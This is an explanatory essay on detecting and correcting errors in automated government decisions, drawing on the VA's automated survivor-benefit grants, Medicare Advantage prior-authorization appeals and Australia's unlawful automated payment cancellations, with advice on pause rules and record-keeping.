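The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) covered about 8,100 of these grants from September 2023 to August 2024. Investigators examined 80 claims in which high blood pressure had caused or contributed to the death, and 80 other claims. They singled out the high blood pressure claims because early tests had suggested a higher risk of error in them.

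The evidence supported most of the grants, but nearly all of them had legal or procedural faults. None of the 160 decisions met the requirements for listing evidence, and most mentioned only the death certificate. In 145 cases the letter left out the "favorable findings", which are facts VA has accepted, such as that the death was connected to service. These findings bind VA in later decisions, so a widow who doesn't know about them may have to argue a point VA has already accepted.

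Other faults mattered less. In 134 cases, an internal summary sheet listed information in the wrong order. In 159 cases, the decision lacked a long explanation that VA's manual required at the time. Staff who decided claims by hand often left it out too, and VA dropped the requirement the same month it learned of the findings.

Nine of the 160 cases involved wrong payments. *A VA system paid out millions in 'improper' claims* (Nieberg, 2026) describes one in which the software approved $22,692 in two days after treating hypertension and pulmonary hypertension as the same condition, although linking them would have required a medical opinion. Other errors included wrong start dates and failures to pay for a caregiver's help.

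The widely reported figures of at least 2% of grants and $2.7 million are lower limits. The best single estimates are 418 grants, or about 5%, and $6.7 million in overpayments and underpayments combined. The estimate of 418 is imprecise because it rests on only nine cases, and its 90% confidence interval runs from 124 to 713 grants. Nieberg notes that investigators found no wrongful denials, but they sampled only grants, so they could not have found any.

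VA had been checking its automated grants throughout. Its checklist covered whether the software had read the data correctly, followed its rules and reached the right outcome. It did not cover whether the letter contained the favourable findings or whether the decision listed the evidence properly, so *s* was zero for those faults. If the checklist had covered them, a reviewer would probably have found the problem in the first file she opened, because almost every file had it.

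A VA analyst had noticed part of the problem in April 2020, about when the automation began, and reported that the decisions listed only the death certificate. The responsible office thought that the decision and the letter together listed enough, and VA closed the report the same month. When the VA Office of Inspector General checked 20 more decisions from September and October 2025, it found similar errors. VA had therefore detected this fault very quickly but still hadn't corrected it more than five years later.

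VA disputed several points. It said its automated decisions complied with the law, which sets no minimum number of favourable findings and does not say which document must contain them. That is a weak defence of letters that only referred survivors to a general list of legal criteria. VA's own pension staff had also agreed with the finding.

VA also objected that the review did not explain why claims involving high blood pressure were more prone to error. The inspector general replied that it had never concluded they were. The sizes of the two groups imply that about five of the nine wrong payments came from the high-blood-pressure sample and four from the other, which is no evidence that either type of claim was more prone to error.

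VA's best argument was that the checklists for software and staff don't need to be identical, because software doesn't vary from case to case as people do. This is a good reason to check fewer files, but not to ask fewer questions about each one.

Finally, Congress was not fully informed about VA's automation. A 2022 law required VA to describe how its modernisation plan would reflect certain principles, including that automation "should not be end-to-end". VA's plan and its 2024 supplement did not disclose that software was granting some survivors' claims with no human involvement. VA's lawyers had advised that the principles were aspirational and did not bar such grants. Even if the lawyers were right, members of Congress could not question an arrangement they didn't know about.

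VA aimed to correct the letters by the end of October 2026, after moving to a new software platform.

### What appeals reveal

Appeals are a good way to discover that a fault exists, because the people who file them know the facts of their own cases. But most people who could appeal don't, so appeals are a poor guide to how common the fault is.

Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 people, 1,000 of them appeal and 800 win. The 80% success rate covers only the people who appealed. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 8% (800 people), if none of the other 9,000 qualified, to 98% (9,800 people), if all of them did.

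The real figures for Medicare Advantage are almost as uninformative. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests to approve treatment, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed. By the same reasoning, between 9% and 98% of all the refusals could have been wrong.

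KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports figures for 2025. The largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of non-urgent requests and overturned 67% of the refusals that people appealed. These figures exclude urgent requests and smaller insurers, so the drop from 81% doesn't show that first decisions improved. Insurers also didn't have to publish the number of appeals, so nobody can use these figures to calculate even a range as wide as the one for 2024.

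Averages also hide large differences between services. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives official figures for three kinds of care after a hospital stay.

| Type of care | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% |
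| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% |

The HHS Office of Inspector General concluded from the 95% that insurers had initially refused some patients care they needed, and reasonably worried about those who never appealed. But a successful appeal doesn't always mean that the first decision was wrong on the evidence available. The doctor may have left a necessary document out of the first request, or the insurer may have given way to avoid the next stage, in which an independent reviewer hears the case and a defeat can lower the plan's public rating.

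A random sample avoids most of these problems. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) sampled 250 refusals that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts and, where necessary, doctors decided the eligible requests again. The report estimated that 13% of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules.

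An earlier review had found that insurers overturned about 75% of the refusals people appealed. That was almost six times the share of all refusals that were wrongful, so successful appeals were a poor measure of how often insurers made mistakes. Appeals could not be relied on to correct the mistakes either. Wrongful refusals that insurers reversed within three months made up only 3% of refused requests, so about three quarters of the wrongful refusals still stood.

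The 13% is approximate because the reviewers had only the records that insurers supplied. Some refusals also followed insurers' own clinical criteria, and Medicare's guidance was too vague to show whether such refusals were allowed.

An appeal or a sampled error is most useful as a lead to other cases. The same investigators also sampled refused payments, including a $108 claim for physical therapy. The insurer found that its software had picked the wrong tax number for the provider, and that the same fault might have affected 163 other requests. If it had just paid the $108, the providers behind the other requests would have had to find the mistake themselves.

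### Auditors who question the rule

An agency's own quality checks usually ask whether the system does what its designers intended. They can't find an error in the intention itself.

Until April 2022, Australian law required officials to reduce or cancel the income support of people who persistently missed compulsory tasks, such as job interviews, without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then let officials decide whether to do so, but the computer went on cancelling payments automatically. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the quality checks were unlikely to catch this, because the agencies assumed the automation was lawful.

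Services Australia, which makes the payments, had nearly spotted the problem a year earlier. When it saw the draft law, it asked the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) about the removal of "must" and said a meeting was "critically important". DEWR replied that it did not intend to change any process, and Services Australia raised no further concerns. DEWR's lawyers thought the policy staff understood the amendment, and the policy staff assumed the lawyers knew how the automation worked.

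Outside lawyers finally noticed the problem in September 2023, while advising DEWR on something else. An agency shouldn't depend on chance discoveries like this. DEWR then commissioned separate outside reviews. For DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the consultancy Deloitte compared the system with operational policy, business rules and IT. A legal review examined whether the decision-making followed the law.

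To do this well, auditors need the legal advice and the log of reported defects as well as the code. The analyst's report of April 2020, for example, would have led an auditor straight to the fault in VA's decisions.

With a language model, auditors have no complete set of rules to compare with the statute. Thomas warned Congress that this lack of transparency could limit VA's ability to detect errors if it uses generative AI for disability claims. Auditors can still change one fact in a file, such as whether the person missed an interview because her child was ill, and see whether the model's decision ever changes.

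### When to stop

Managers who learn of a fault can nearly always find a reason to wait for more evidence. A rule they agreed to before launch makes waiting harder to justify.

Suppose an agency expects its system to get 2% of decisions wrong and checks 200 random decisions a month. It should find about four errors a month. If it pauses the system whenever it finds ten or more, chance alone will cause a pause about once every 11 years. If the error rate jumps to 8%, the agency has a 96% chance of pausing within a month. A rise to 4% would trigger a pause in only 28% of months, so the agency should also add up its results over longer periods to catch smaller increases.

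An agency should act on some warnings without waiting for a count of errors. If lawyers give credible advice that a rule is unlawful, every decision under that rule is suspect. The agency could commit to pausing the system within, say, ten working days unless it obtains written advice that the rule is lawful. Someone who doesn't depend on the system's savings or reputation should have the power to order the pause.

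DEWR took almost ten months to pause the cancellations after the lawyers' warning. It spent the time on meetings and draft advice, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised the lack of urgency. Pausing immediately would have cost little. The system made 985 unlawful cancellations in about 27 months, so at the average rate about 350 of them came during the delay. The people DEWR later compensated received about A$1,450 each on average, so continuing to pay all 350 would have cost roughly A$500,000, even if DEWR could lawfully have cancelled every payment.

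The pause also has to cover everything the fault affects. DEWR stopped cancellations under one section of the law in July 2024, but the system then automatically cancelled another 45 people's payments under a different section before DEWR paused those cancellations in September. Letters to recipients also need to change. In February 2025, Services Australia was still warning people that they might lose their payments the next time they missed a requirement.

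People keep their money if the agency pauses cancellations while it investigates, but pausing automated grants makes applicants wait, so the agency needs staff who can take over. Scott Hope of Disabled American Veterans, who supports automation, told Nieberg that software might handle 2,000 claims a day where people could handle 100. At those rates, a pause of ten working days would leave 19,000 claims undecided, which staff would need another 190 working days to clear.

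Few agencies can afford to keep enough officials to replace the system entirely. They can keep a smaller group practiced in handling cases, choose in advance which applicants come first, and make provisional payments to people who would otherwise have nothing to live on. They can also pause the system only for the kinds of case that the fault could affect.

The agency should also decide in advance what it will require before restarting the system. In August 2026 DEWR said it intended to resume two of the paused functions on 26 October and the rest in stages into early 2027. It was testing and documenting every decision process that might affect someone's payment.

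### Records and reopening past cases

After stopping the system, the agency has to find the people it has already harmed. It can do this only if it has kept, for every decision:

- the documents and data as the system received them
- the version of the software or model, with its rules or instructions
- the system's output and any change an official made
- the letter that the person received.

Checking a decision requires the records as they stood at the time, because someone may have corrected an address or a wage since then. The agency also has to keep those records long enough for errors to be found. VA's incomplete lists of evidence went uncorrected for more than five years, so records deleted after two would have been little help. The records are sensitive, so the agency should restrict who can open them.

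A decision letter is useful for finding errors as well as for keeping records. VA's letters to survivors listed evidence in vague terms such as "The application", without the form's name or the date it arrived. A widow who had sent in two forms could not tell whether VA had considered both, or whether it had used the right date to start her payments. If the letter named each document and the facts that decided the claim, she could check them against what she knew.

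With good records, the agency can correct the fault, run all the past cases through the new version and list those with a different result. This will not catch every error, so if the new version changes 6,000 of 100,000 decisions, officials should also check a random sample of the other 94,000. If they find three errors in 300 files, about 940 of the 94,000 decisions are probably wrong, though the number could plausibly be between 200 and 2,700.

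When a corrected language model is rerun on a case, the result may change by chance and not because of the correction. The agency should therefore run both the old and the new version several times on a sample of cases. This is possible only if the supplier still provides the old version, so the contract should require it.

The agency should then reopen the affected cases itself. If it waits for complaints, it will mostly help the people who would have appealed anyway. A benefits office can avoid some of the long delays that followed Robodebt by paying what its own records show it owes before it asks claimants for anything more.

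DEWR reviewed all 964 people's cases without waiting for them to complain, but it put much of the burden on them and did not contact them until June 2025, 21 months after the lawyers' warning and more than three years after the earliest cancellations. It offered compensation only to those it believed would have kept their payments if an official had considered their circumstances. By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received a total of about A$873,000.

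Anyone DEWR turned down could send more information, and anyone with further losses, such as penalties for missed bills, could make a separate claim. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found this unfair because people had to track down old evidence to correct the government's mistake. DEWR did not tell them in its first letter when or why it had cancelled their payments.

DEWR could reasonably say that some people would have lost their payments anyway, but old files are a poor basis for identifying them. Between July and September 2024, 61% of decisions that someone could not meet the requirements relied on information the person had only just disclosed. The Ombudsman recommended asking people about their losses, and helping them to answer, before deciding what to pay.
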